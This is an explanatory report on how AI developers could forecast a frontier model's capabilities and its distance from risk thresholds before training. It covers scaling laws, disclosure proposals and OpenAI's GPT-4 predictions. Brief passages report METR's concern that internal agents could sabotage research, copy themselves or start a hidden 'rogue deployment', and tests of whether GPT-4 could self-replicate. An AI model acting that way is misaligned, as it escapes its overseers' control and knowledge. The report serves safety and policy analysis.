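# Stating a frontier AI model's expected capabilities, and its distance from risk thresholds, before training

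## What a developer would be forecasting, and when

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system at least as capable as the best that exist, and a frontier training run is the long computation meant to produce one. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind start these runs with only a partial idea of what the model will be able to do. Developers often find out only once they have built it, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Some of its capabilities may be dangerous, such as helping a user make a biological weapon or break into a network. Many companies have therefore published safety policies, most of which define capability levels at which the company would strengthen its safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, covers twelve such policies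 and lists such levels in nine.

In an advance forecast, a developer states before a training run starts what capability it expects the model to reach. The developer can also state how unsure it is and how far the expected capability lies below a level it has defined as dangerous. This distance is the model's threshold proximity.

Forecasting a model's capabilities before training gives the developer time to prepare. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body of large AI developers), a team that expects a planned model to go well beyond current ones may work through the threats in advance. It can then recommend extra safeguards, closer monitoring during training, or changes to the training data, which are much easier to make before training than after.

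### How a developer makes a frontier model

A developer first plans how large the model will be, what data it will learn from, and how much compute (how many arithmetic operations) the training run will use. Engineers then train much smaller models in roughly the same way, to find mistakes using less compute and to see how results improve with model size.

The first full-scale stage is pretraining, which produces a base model. The model's internal settings, called weights, start out random. The model processes a very large body of text and code split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, gives three to four months as the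 usual outside estimate for the length of the largest runs.

Post-training covers everything the developer does to the model after pretraining, including fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training program reinforces whatever earned a good score. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, describes RL as the stage that teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful and honest assistant (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Staff usually work with the model inside the company for a while before its public release. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a model could pose a risk even before release if it can act on its own, deceive its testers, or help a sophisticated attacker who steals the weights.

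"Before the run" can mean before pretraining or before any later RL run. A company can put one base model through several RL runs, months apart, and each may add a good deal of ability. For example, gw guesses that OpenAI may have drawn GPT-6.2 and an unreleased internal model from a single pretraining run. Forecasting is easier before an RL run than before pretraining, since the base model already exists and anyone with access can test it. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers' assessment teams already try to identify both pretraining and post-training runs that could bring a jump in ability. They consider the planned compute, algorithmic improvements, the kinds of input the model will handle, and whether the company intends a major launch.

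The border between the stages is getting less clear. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that algorithmic progress can blur it. A developer making an advance forecast therefore has to name the training run and its start date. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the forecast was made before the run began.

### The quantities involved

Loss is the number that developers can follow most closely through pretraining. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, builds it up from single tokens. Take a text, look up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and take the negative logarithm of that probability. The result is the token's surprisal: close to zero if the model was nearly certain of the right token, large if it thought the token unlikely. Loss is the average surprisal over all T tokens of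 the text:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token t, given all earlier tokens)

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so either can be calculated from the other. If a model always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter, its loss is about 1.39 using natural logarithms and its perplexity is 4, the same as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Loss is also called log-perplexity. Pachocki gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, which corresponds to a perplexity of roughly 2.7 if he uses natural logarithms.

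The measurement is informative only if it uses held-out data, meaning text that the model did not see in training. Scores also vary with the dataset and with how the text is cut into tokens, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. A forecast of "a loss of 0.75" therefore has no meaning unless the developer specifies the dataset and tokenization.

Raw compute is a poor basis for comparing training runs from different years, because methods improve and the same number of operations achieves more. Effective compute corrects for this. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". Two years of such progress in a single year would make it 81-fold. Developers can measure the increase in compute directly, but they have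 to estimate the algorithmic gain by asking how much more compute the old methods would have needed for the same result, and two careful teams could disagree about the answer.

Loss and effective compute do not describe abilities a user would recognise, so developers turn to downstream tasks, which test something the model can do, such as fixing a bug in a program. Scores on these tasks depend on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability through prompting, tools or fine-tuning. Developers can easily do too little of this work. In its log of changes to its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) records that some of its 2024 evaluations lacked basic techniques such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company thought there was little risk that it had seriously underestimated its models.

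A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability, defined in advance, at which a developer has said stronger safeguards are needed. In version 3.4 of its policy, effective July 2026, Anthropic sets one for automated AI research. It will treat the threshold as met if its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than about five times the cost. It will also treat the threshold as met if it observes *or expects* a doubling in the rate of AI progress, provided that automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling, so this second condition already allows for a forecast.

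The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compares capability thresholds with two alternatives in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). Compute thresholds are easy to measure but are a poor indicator of danger. Risk thresholds set a tolerable probability of harm, but nobody can yet estimate the actual probability well. The Forum regards capability thresholds as a workable compromise, though still an indirect proxy for risk.

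### A measurement, an early warning and a forecast

When a company announces that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, it may be making one of three different kinds of statement.

"The model completed 62% of the tasks" is a measurement of a finished model. It can be wrong, for instance because of poor elicitation, but someone else can repeat the test on the same model. The periodic evaluations that companies schedule under their safety policies produce measurements of this kind.

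A developer can get an early warning during training if, for example, the model is doing much better on biology questions halfway through than its predecessor did at the same point. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers who track loss on technical texts, or scores on inexpensive automated tests, during training and investigate when the results depart from the pattern of earlier generations. It also cautions that extrapolating final capabilities from early snapshots is "challenging". By this time the developer has spent part of its budget and has weights that somebody could steal, but it can still stop the run.

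An example of an advance forecast is "We expect the model we start training in March to complete about 55% of these tasks." The forecaster has only the plan, the small trial models and the record of earlier models to go on. At least one company already has internal forecasts of some sort. According to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German repost of METR's report, METR's staff assessed Anthropic between August and October 2026 and had access to internal data that included forecasts of future models' metrics.

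### From compute to danger in five steps

A forecaster has to make five successive inferences to get from a training plan to a claim about danger, and each can fail in its own way.

1. *Compute to loss.* The developer estimates the base model's loss from the planned effective compute, usually by extending a curve through smaller or earlier models, and the curve can bend. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that loss at OpenAI fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from then on. Anyone who had extended the older line by a year would have missed by 0.13, which is more than the whole distance between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Their line runs against release dates, though, and a developer that knows its own compute and methods ought to do better than the calendar.

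2. *Loss to task score.* A small and well-predicted fall in loss can bring an ability that nobody predicted. Pachocki writes that it was "not at all clear a priori" that his company's models would become so strong in cybersecurity and mathematics at the losses where they did.

3. *Base model to post-trained model with tools.* Post-training can raise scores a long way while the loss of the base model hardly moves. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's figures as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, so that nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. If he is right, a forecaster who looked only at loss would have expected those years to bring almost nothing.

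4. *Test score to real-world danger.* A test may leave out whatever makes the real thing hard, or whatever makes it easy. Cybersecurity tests typically use "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model hunts for a planted secret, and the Frontier Model Forum says that these cover only limited aspects of real attacks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show models managing much shorter pieces of real work than benchmark results would suggest. He is writing about ordinary research tasks, and it does not follow that tests for weapons knowledge err in the same direction.

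5. *Danger to the defined threshold.* The definition may be too loose for anyone to say on which side of it a model falls. When it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed its AI-research threshold of the time, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Its policy of July 2026 concedes that the company cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will decide such questions.

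If a company struggles to tell where a finished model falls relative to a threshold, as in the last item, its forecast for a model it has not yet trained must be at least as uncertain.

Errors from the separate steps add up, although some may cancel: weak elicitation makes a model look less dangerous than it is, and tidy test tasks may do the opposite. A developer does not have to go through all five steps. It can stop at loss, where it has the firmest ground and tells an outsider least, or at a task score, which seems to me​

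## A 2025 proposal: what to share before training begins

Haydn Belfield's short paper *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) proposed that AI companies disclose a set of facts about each frontier training run before starting it, including how capable they expect the model to be. Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, based the proposal on promises that many of the largest companies had already made. Most of the paper concerns what those promises would mean in practice and who should receive which details.

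### The promises made in Seoul

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are voluntary. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, along with companies from France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. Four more had joined by December 2025, according to METR. The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in a database of AI policy documents. Four clauses bear on advance forecasts:

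- Clause I: companies assess the risks of their models throughout their life, including "as appropriate, before and during training".
- Clause II: they set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, and monitor how close a model is to breaching one.
- Clause IV: they develop and deploy a model further only if they judge that the remaining risk would stay below the thresholds. In the extreme case they do not develop it at all.
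- Clause VII: they are open with the public about all of this, unless openness would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. They still share fuller detail with "trusted actors", including the government of the country where they have their headquarters.

Belfield combines clauses I and VII to argue that if a company assesses a model's risks before training, and has promised to be open about its assessments, it should tell somebody outside the company something before training starts. He uses clause IV to argue that companies should also explain how they will watch for surprises during the run. He does not use clause II, although it comes closest to a duty to report how close a model is to a risk threshold.

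Clause IV also supports his case for a reason he does not state. A company can stop a training run halfway, but by then it has a partly trained model. To avoid developing a model whose risks it cannot contain, it needs some estimate of that model's abilities before training begins.

The wording is loose, however, because both clauses that Belfield joins include "as appropriate", and the company decides what is appropriate. Earlier promises of this kind had a mixed record. At the previous summit, at Bletchley Park, four developers agreed to let the British government test their models before release, but three of them had yet to do so by late April 2024, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

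### What a company would share

Belfield lists eight items that a company could share before a run:

1. when it expects training to begin and end;
2. how much compute it expects to use;
3. what the pretraining data contains, for example whether it includes biological sequences;
4. how capable it expects the model to be, and whether that capability will approach any risk threshold;
5. how it will monitor capabilities and risks during training;
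6. where the computing cluster is, who owns it, how large it is and what powers it;
7. how it protects the site, the staff and the systems;
8. who will test the model, with what resources and for how long.

The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023), a menu of possible practices, had already suggested that developers tell governments about "predicted dangerous capabilities" before training. It also suggested that they justify going ahead and provide evidence from smaller models that the full run would not be unacceptably risky. Belfield's list has no equivalent of the small-model evidence, which is an important omission, as the next part shows.

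The fourth item is a forecast, though Belfield does not call it one. He suggests that companies express it on their own scales, such as Anthropic's AI Safety Levels or Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels. He does not say which tests the forecast should refer to, whether it should include a probability, or how near counts as "approaching". A company could satisfy the proposal by writing that it expects the new model to be stronger than the last one and to stay below the next threshold, a statement that would be hard to prove wrong afterwards.

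The companies' own scales also had gaps. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), Anthropic expected to reach its fourth safety level within two years but had not yet specified which capabilities would place a model there. Without that definition, a company cannot state how far a model is from the level. The same paper recommends, for a government-led project, setting the level at which a developer must report a capability below the level at which the risk becomes unacceptable. Applying this to Belfield's fourth item would give "approach" a definite meaning, because the company would have to say so whenever it expected the model to pass the lower level.

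### Checking a forecast against the inputs

Because an outsider cannot test a model before it is trained, Belfield proposes comparing the stated capability with three other things the company has disclosed: the length of the training run, the compute and the size of the dataset. Scaling laws describe how models improve as developers add compute and data, and they imply that these quantities should be in proportion to each other. An official can have more confidence in each of the four if they are consistent, and has a reason to ask questions if they are not.

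Part of this check is simple arithmetic:

compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds of training

Suppose a company reports a cluster of 100,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, and a training run of 100 days, which comes to about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations. If the company had declared only 10²⁶, the cluster would finish in 29 days, and an official could reasonably ask what the other 71 were for. The size of the dataset allows a second check. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per model parameter per token of text, so 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations on 30 trillion tokens imply a model of roughly two trillion parameters. An expert could judge whether the company would plausibly train a model of that size.

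The developer supplies all these numbers and could make them agree if it wanted to mislead. But outsiders can find independent evidence about some of them. Belfield points out that satellite data can reveal gas turbines on a site or a connection to a nearby power plant. So the check seems to me a fairly good test of whether the company has described the *run* honestly.

It is much weaker on capability. Even an official who knew a run's exact compute would know rather little about what to expect, because the relationship between inputs and capability keeps changing. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Taken at face value, this means a run with the same compute as last year's could match a run from last year with anywhere from 3 to 60 times as much, a twentyfold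 range. For comparison, GPT-4 used about 10,000 times the training compute of GPT-2, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025). On a logarithmic scale, one year's uncertainty about algorithms is therefore about a third of the gap between those two models.

Belfield's list would also have given little warning of the gains that Mowshowitz attributes to post-training at OpenAI, because it has a single figure for compute and describes only the pretraining data. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that letting a finished model compute for longer on each problem can raise its effective capability far beyond what training compute would suggest.

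The check can still expose a gross understatement, such as a forecast of no gain from a run with ten times the compute of the company's last one. It would miss an understated forecast for a run with ordinary inputs and an unusually good RL method, which may be the more worrying case. It would also raise a false alarm when a company with a real algorithmic advance forecasts high capability from modest compute. To explain the mismatch honestly, the company would have to reveal the advance, which is what it least wants to share.

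Belfield writes only that a mismatch "could prompt further questions", and he accepts that scaling laws are not an exact science. In the longer paper, he concedes that proposals based on compute would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly. Results from smaller models trained with the same methods would be better evidence than the inputs, because they would reflect at least some of the algorithmic gain. In 2023, the UK government suggested giving outside evaluators access to such model families for forecasting.

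### What the disclosure is for

Belfield claims three benefits, the first of which is time to prepare. Governments used to learn of a powerful new model from the company's blog post, so they reacted late and perhaps overreacted. With notice, cybersecurity agencies, police, schools and retraining services could get ready, and evaluators could have staff free when training ends. Much of this depends more on the dates than on the forecast. A testing institute that knows a large model will be finished in June can plan for June even if the company has badly misjudged the model's abilities.

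The second is better risk assessment, which depends directly on how good the forecast is. The training dataset can help. For instance, biological sequence data in it would be a reason to look at biological capabilities.

Third, sharing this information would help hold the company accountable. Anyone with its earlier statement could compare it with the finished model and ask whether the promised testers got as many weeks as the company had promised. This works only if the statement is precise enough to be proved wrong. The statement also leaves open what the company will do if the forecast is alarming. According to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), most companies' policies use phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development. An official who learned that a model would approach a threshold could not predict the company's response from such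 a policy.

The main reason not to wait and test the model once it exists is that a powerful AI model can do harm while it is still inside the company, as METR argued in an essay of the same month, *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. Testing before release makes sense for cars and toys because they mostly endanger the customer. Besides the risk of stolen weights, METR points to employees who might misuse a model in secret, and to agents that might pursue goals nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying themselves elsewhere.

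METR adds that training is harder to reverse than release. A company can withdraw a model from public use, but once the weights exist, someone could steal them. METR therefore urges companies to forecast the capabilities of future models and to avoid developing any that their safeguards could not handle.

In early 2025 the danger from agents inside companies was largely a prediction, but by June 2026 there was some evidence for it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an assessment of internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The assessment concluded that agents there plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. It does not show that any agents had done so, but it gives more reason to pay attention to the period before release.

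Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, goes further and wants governments to be able to prohibit training runs above a compute limit and monitor the specialised chips used for them. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 of these chips, but a cluster of only a few can run it afterwards. Even if a company deleted a dangerous model, other countries might have no way to verify that every copy was gone, so he concludes that it is far easier never to train such a model. He thinks arrangements that rely on companies reporting their own results suit only governments willing to accept much less assurance.

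Belfield's longer paper lies between these positions. At first, companies would only notify the government of a planned run. Later they might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, with evidence of the capabilities they expect. Eventually a regulator might have to approve the run, as regulators already do for rocket launches. The forecast matters more at each stage, because an error in a notification would waste some of an evaluator's preparation, while an error in an application for approval could stop a harmless run or let a dangerous one through.

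### Objections, and how well the replies hold up

Belfield responds to the objection about burden by arguing that documentation costs little compared with a frontier run, and that companies "will already hold all of the information". This is convincing for seven of his eight items. A company cannot start a run without knowing how much compute it will use and where, and it ought to have plans for security and testing.

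For expected capability, he says only that companies *should* have predictions, since they need them to keep their other commitments. There is little evidence that they had them in early 2025. METR's survey of safety policies that March found that companies typically scheduled evaluations during training, before deployment and after deployment, and it did not mention the planning stage. The following month, the Frontier Model Forum was still saying that better automated tests and training metrics "could help" to identify worrying models early. By autumn 2026, at least Anthropic had internal forecasts of future models' metrics, which METR's staff saw, but it is unclear whether those forecasts covered dangerous capabilities. Some companies would have to do new work to make a forecast worth sharing, though that work would cost little compared with the training run.

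*Commercial secrecy.* Rivals could infer a developer's release plans and costs from start dates and compute, and would learn from an expected capability what they have to beat. Belfield replies that companies and governments should weigh these drawbacks against the public benefit. He says this about most of the items but does not do the weighing himself. Charnock and colleagues, in their April 2026 paper on models that companies use internally, agree that news of a pretraining run well before release is sensitive. They suggest that developers inform auditors and regulators first and publish after a short delay, or publish only summaries.

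If a large training run takes three or four months, a forecast published four months late comes out when the model already exists. Schools and employers would get no advance warning, though a regulator who had received the original forecast could still check it against the result. Attitudes to secrecy may be changing anyway, since OpenAI has now published loss figures for its own models.

Disclosure can add risk. Security details would help attackers, so Belfield would have companies give them to governments and say publicly only that their security is adequate. He is less worried about disclosing where a cluster is, since very large ones are hard to hide. He hardly discusses the danger of publishing the forecast itself. If a company says publicly that a model will probably pass a threshold for cyberattacks, thieves learn which weights are worth stealing, and competitors may hurry. Charnock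 and colleagues similarly worry that revealing a large shift of compute towards internal use could encourage racing. METR compares the problem to the disclosure of software flaws, where the finder does not announce the flaw at once. It also admits that keeping a model's existence secret gives some protection.

Companies that exchange plans privately may look like a cartel under competition law. Belfield argues that sharing sensitive information with the public or a government, rather than with a select group of competitors, should avoid this problem. Companies that need to compare security practices can share only what is necessary or go through a third party.

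Legal liability is a further difficulty. Belfield raises it only for training data, where openness might supply evidence for copyright lawsuits. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, warn that a duty to disclose safety tests may discourage some developers from testing rigorously. The same could happen with forecasts. If a company predicts in writing that a model will be dangerous and then trains it, the prediction could help anyone who later sues, so the company's lawyers might prefer to have no written forecast. Kolt and colleagues propose "safe harbours", rules that protect companies from liability for what they report. Only a legislature can grant that protection, so a purely voluntary scheme cannot offer it.

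### Who should be told

Kolt and colleagues sort information by who would receive it. Details of upcoming training runs, including compute and methods, would go only to governments. Information about risks and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers, if those developers contribute their own reports. An advance forecast belongs partly in each group, since it contains information about both a company's commercial position and a risk. They acknowledge that the categories overlap and do not define an exact boundary.

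| Recipient | What it could do with a forecast | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Home government | Prepare defences, question the company, perhaps one day refuse permission | Needs technical staff and secure systems |
| Outside evaluator | Plan tests, compare the forecast with smaller models | Usually depends on the company's consent |
| Other developers | Strengthen their own safeguards in time | May race to catch up |
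| The public | Prepare, and hold the company to its word | Likely to get only a vague summary |

Both Belfield and Kolt and colleagues would give the most information to governments, but Kolt and colleagues would do so only if the government can keep the information secure, understand it, act on it and judge it impartially. They call this combination a new "muscle" that governments have yet to develop. The Seoul definition of a home government is also narrow. An American company can satisfy it by informing the US government, even if its data centre is in another country and many of its users are in a third. The company can choose whether to treat other governments as trusted actors.

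The most useful part of a forecast for other developers is the warning. If one company expects its next model to give real help with biological weapons, its rivals have reason to think theirs may soon do the same, and they can act on that without knowing the compute figure or the start date. The UK government's 2023 document suggests a way to pass on such a warning, in which companies report to a government that then gives the industry an aggregated or anonymous version. There are so few companies at the frontier, though, that others may soon work out which one made an anonymous report.

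Evaluators may be better placed to review a forecast than Belfield's paper suggests. In 2026, four competing companies gave METR access to non-public information, so secrecy need not prevent a company from sharing a forecast with an outside evaluator. Those companies were showing METR models they had already built, and an evaluator has no authority to stop a training run. But an evaluator with access to the smaller trial models could test whether the forecast follows from them, which neither the public nor most government offices could do.

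## GPT-4 in 2023: a loss and a coding score predicted from smaller models

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is the best-known case of a developer using small trial models to forecast a frontier model's performance. The "Predictable Scaling" section of the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives two forecasts, one of the model's final loss and one of how often it would solve a set of programming problems. Both were close to the measured results.

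OpenAI wanted training methods that behave predictably at every size, mainly because a developer can try many settings on a small model, but this is impractical on a run the size of GPT-4. OpenAI writes in its launch post, *GPT-4*, that it spent two years rebuilding its software, trained GPT-3.5 as a first "test run", and fixed the bugs this exposed. GPT-4 then became its first large model whose training performance it could predict accurately. The forecast also helped OpenAI check the run, since a loss well above the prediction would have suggested that something had gone wrong.

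### The law for loss

OpenAI fitted this formula to its small models:

loss = a × C^b + c

C is the training compute, which OpenAI measures as a fraction of GPT-4's. The number a sets the size of the first term. The exponent b is negative, so every tenfold increase in compute shrinks that term by the same proportion. The constant c is the "irreducible" loss that would remain however much compute the developer used. For GPT-4 itself, C is 1, so the predicted loss is a + c.

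The formula comes from *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), in which Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues found that it fitted models of images, video and mathematics. The loss has a floor because data is partly unpredictable. For example, nobody can be certain what name a programmer will give a variable. The researchers interpret c as an estimate of this unpredictability, and the first term as an approximation of how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. They could not yet estimate the floor for ordinary language and left it out of their curve for language. That curve had an exponent of −0.048, which means that ten times the compute lowered the loss by about a tenth.

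OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from models trained with the same methods and at most about a ten-thousandth of the compute. It measured loss on its internal code, which it had kept out of the training data. OpenAI staff still described that code as their best held-out test when they discussed a later model, according to *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on that conversation.

OpenAI says the fitted curve predicted GPT-4's loss "with high accuracy". The company published a chart but no percentage error and no values for a, b or c. It also withheld the model's size and training compute, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation. *Retrospective on GPT-4 predictions after the release of GPT-4*, a post on LessWrong, gives the loss as about 1.2 bits per word, based on OpenAI's chart.

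### A worked extrapolation, with invented figures

Suppose a developer trains three small models with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute and measures losses of 3.00, 2.60 and 2.28. It now plans a run with 1,000,000 units, 10,000 times the compute of its largest trial. These numbers are invented.

The loss falls by 0.40 over the first tenfold step and by 0.32 over the second, so each fall is 0.8 times the one before. The first term therefore shrinks to 0.8 of its size with each step, and it must start at 2.00 to fall by 0.40 in the first. Subtracting 2.00 from the starting loss leaves a floor of 1.00. The exponent b is about −0.097, because 10 to that power is about 0.8.

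The full run is four tenfold steps beyond the largest trial. The first term is 1.28 at the largest trial, so at the full run it should be 1.28 × 0.8⁴, or about 0.52. Adding the floor gives a forecast of 1.52.

Now suppose the developer assumes a slightly different floor and fits the best curve it can to the same three runs:

| Assumed floor | Largest miss on the small runs | Forecast for the full run |
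|---|---|---|
| 0 (no floor) | 0.010 | 1.31 |
| 0.90 | 0.002 | 1.50 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.52 |
| 1.10 | 0.002 | 1.56 |

Moving the floor by 0.10 barely changes the fit to the small runs but shifts the forecast by about 0.03. Without a floor, the fitted curve still passes within 0.01 of every small run, but the forecast drops by 0.21.

An error of 0.01 in one small run can also shift the forecast for the large run by 0.08 or 0.09. If the third model had come out at 2.29 instead of 2.28, perhaps because of its random starting weights, the exact fit would have a floor of 1.22 and the forecast would be 1.61. At 2.27, the floor would be 0.71 and the forecast 1.43. A developer can reduce this problem by training more models over a wider range of compute and keeping its methods the same throughout.

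An error of a few hundredths may still matter for what the model can do. Henighan and colleagues fine-tuned their image models to classify pictures and found that accuracy kept improving smoothly with model size even after the original loss had levelled off near its lower limit.

### The law for the coding score

For a result that means more to a user, OpenAI turned to HumanEval, a set of problems that each ask for a short Python function. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI found an approximate law for groups of these problems:

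−average of log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

Here α and k are positive constants (this k is unrelated to the number of attempts). The left-hand side is zero if the model always succeeds and grows as it fails more often. Averaging logarithms gives a lot of weight to problems the model rarely solves. If its pass rates on two problems are 90% and 1%, the ordinary average is 45.5%, but the average logarithm is the same as for a pass rate of 9.5% on both. A correct forecast of this quantity therefore does not determine the ordinary score. GPT-4 scored 67.0% on HumanEval, against 48.1% for GPT-3.5, and OpenAI published no forecast of the 67.0%.

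The formula has no floor, which implies that enough compute would bring every pass rate to 100%. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) adds a floor to OpenAI's law.

OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well its smaller models did on them. It then extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, a smaller extrapolation than the one for loss. The published chart covers only the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. OpenAI writes that its predictions for the other five groups were almost as accurate, the main exception being that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

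OpenAI does not explain the exception. It may arise because the measure is very sensitive when pass rates are close to 100%. If the predicted pass rate is 99% and the actual rate is 97%, the left-hand side of the formula is three times as large as predicted, although a user would hardly notice the difference. OpenAI also notes that performance on a single problem sometimes gets worse as models grow.

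Leaving out the hardest problems is a more serious limit for predicting dangerous abilities. OpenAI restricted the law to problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once, because the logarithm of zero is undefined and very low pass rates take a huge number of attempts to measure. The method can project how an existing weak ability will grow, but it gives no forecast for tasks at which all the small models fail, which is where an entirely new ability would appear.

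### When OpenAI made the predictions

In the launch post, OpenAI says that it predicted the loss "in advance". According to the more exact account in the technical report, OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the run started, without using any partial results. For HumanEval, OpenAI registered its predictions "before training completed", using only information from before training. OpenAI does not give a more precise date or say where it registered them.

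By a strict standard, the loss prediction was not an advance forecast, and the coding prediction may not have been one either. The assurance about partial results matters because a forecast that drew on the run would be much less impressive. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) reports that a developer can generally estimate a model's final loss once training is about a third complete. If OpenAI's account is accurate, it could have made both predictions before the run, and they are good evidence that the method worked.

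Nobody outside OpenAI could use the predictions as a warning, because the company published them together with the results. GPT-4 had finished training about seven months earlier, in August 2022, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*. Readers have to trust that OpenAI would also have reported a failure, and that it did not make other predictions that turned out badly.

### Hindsight Neglect, where the trend reversed

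OpenAI included a counterexample in the same chapter, taken from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the contest, which drew 99 entries and awarded 11 prizes.

One winner was Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds rather than its outcome. The prompt begins with ten solved examples in which every good bet wins and every bad bet loses. In the next case, which breaks this pattern, David has a 94% chance of losing 50 dollars and a 6% chance of earning 5. He plays and earns 5. The right answer is that he made a bad decision.

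Small models answered roughly at random. At around 10²² operations of training compute, accuracy fell below chance and, in several model families, kept falling. A forecaster who extended that trend would have expected GPT-4 to do very badly, but it did well.

Google researchers had already seen such reversals in PaLM, whose largest version had about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) found that performance on six of the eleven tasks fell with model size and then rose again, while only four still declined steadily. They tentatively suggest that such tasks contain an easier "distractor" task, which in Hindsight Neglect would be checking whether the bet paid off. On this account, small models can do neither task, medium-sized ones do the distractor, and large ones can ignore it.

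Size alone may not explain GPT-4's result, because McKenzie and colleagues could not tell whether OpenAI had tested the model before or after training it on human feedback. But PaLM's recovery across several sizes makes size a likely cause. Performance can also improve with scale and then get worse, as it did on another prize-winning task, which tests whether instructions hidden in a model's input can mislead it.

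For safety, failing to predict a recovery is the more worrying error. If a dangerous skill followed the same path as Hindsight Neglect, a company would see its trial models getting worse at it and conclude that the full model was nothing to worry about. An accurate loss forecast would not correct that mistake, since the smaller models' loss kept falling smoothly while their accuracy on Hindsight Neglect went down.

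### What OpenAI did not forecast

The results that drew most attention in 2023 were GPT-4's scores on human exams, and OpenAI published no forecasts for them. The scores improved very unevenly:

| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Bar exam (approximate percentile) | 10th | 90th |
| Graduate Record Examination, writing | 4 out of 6 | 4 out of 6 |
| AMC 10, a school mathematics contest | 36 out of 150 | 30 out of 150 |
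| AMC 12, for older pupils | 30 out of 150 | 60 out of 150 |

Nobody could have predicted this pattern from a single loss figure. According to the LessWrong retrospective, one outsider predicted that GPT-4 would score 79.4% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, but it scored 86.4%.

OpenAI did not forecast dangerous capabilities either. After training, it had more than 50 outside experts examine the model in areas including weapons and cybersecurity. They found, for example, that GPT-4 could explain some software vulnerabilities but was poor at building attacks that exploited them. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether early versions could copy themselves and acquire resources without help, and found them ineffective at this. It did not have the final version and could not fine-tune the models it was given, so even these tests of trained models left some doubt about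 what the final version could do.

OpenAI also measured the effect of post-training only afterwards. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made the model much better at resisting common misconceptions and made its stated confidence less reliable, but it didn't change scores on multiple-choice exam questions on average. A forecaster in 2022 could therefore ignore post-training and still get exam results roughly right. That became much harder once companies began to get large gains from reinforcement learning.

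### Forecasts since GPT-4

In the technical report, OpenAI said it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before large training runs begin, and hoped that other developers would do the same. Neither OpenAI nor any other frontier developer appears to have published a comparable task forecast since. OpenAI's 2026 loss figures are not comparable because they are not forecasts of what a model can do.

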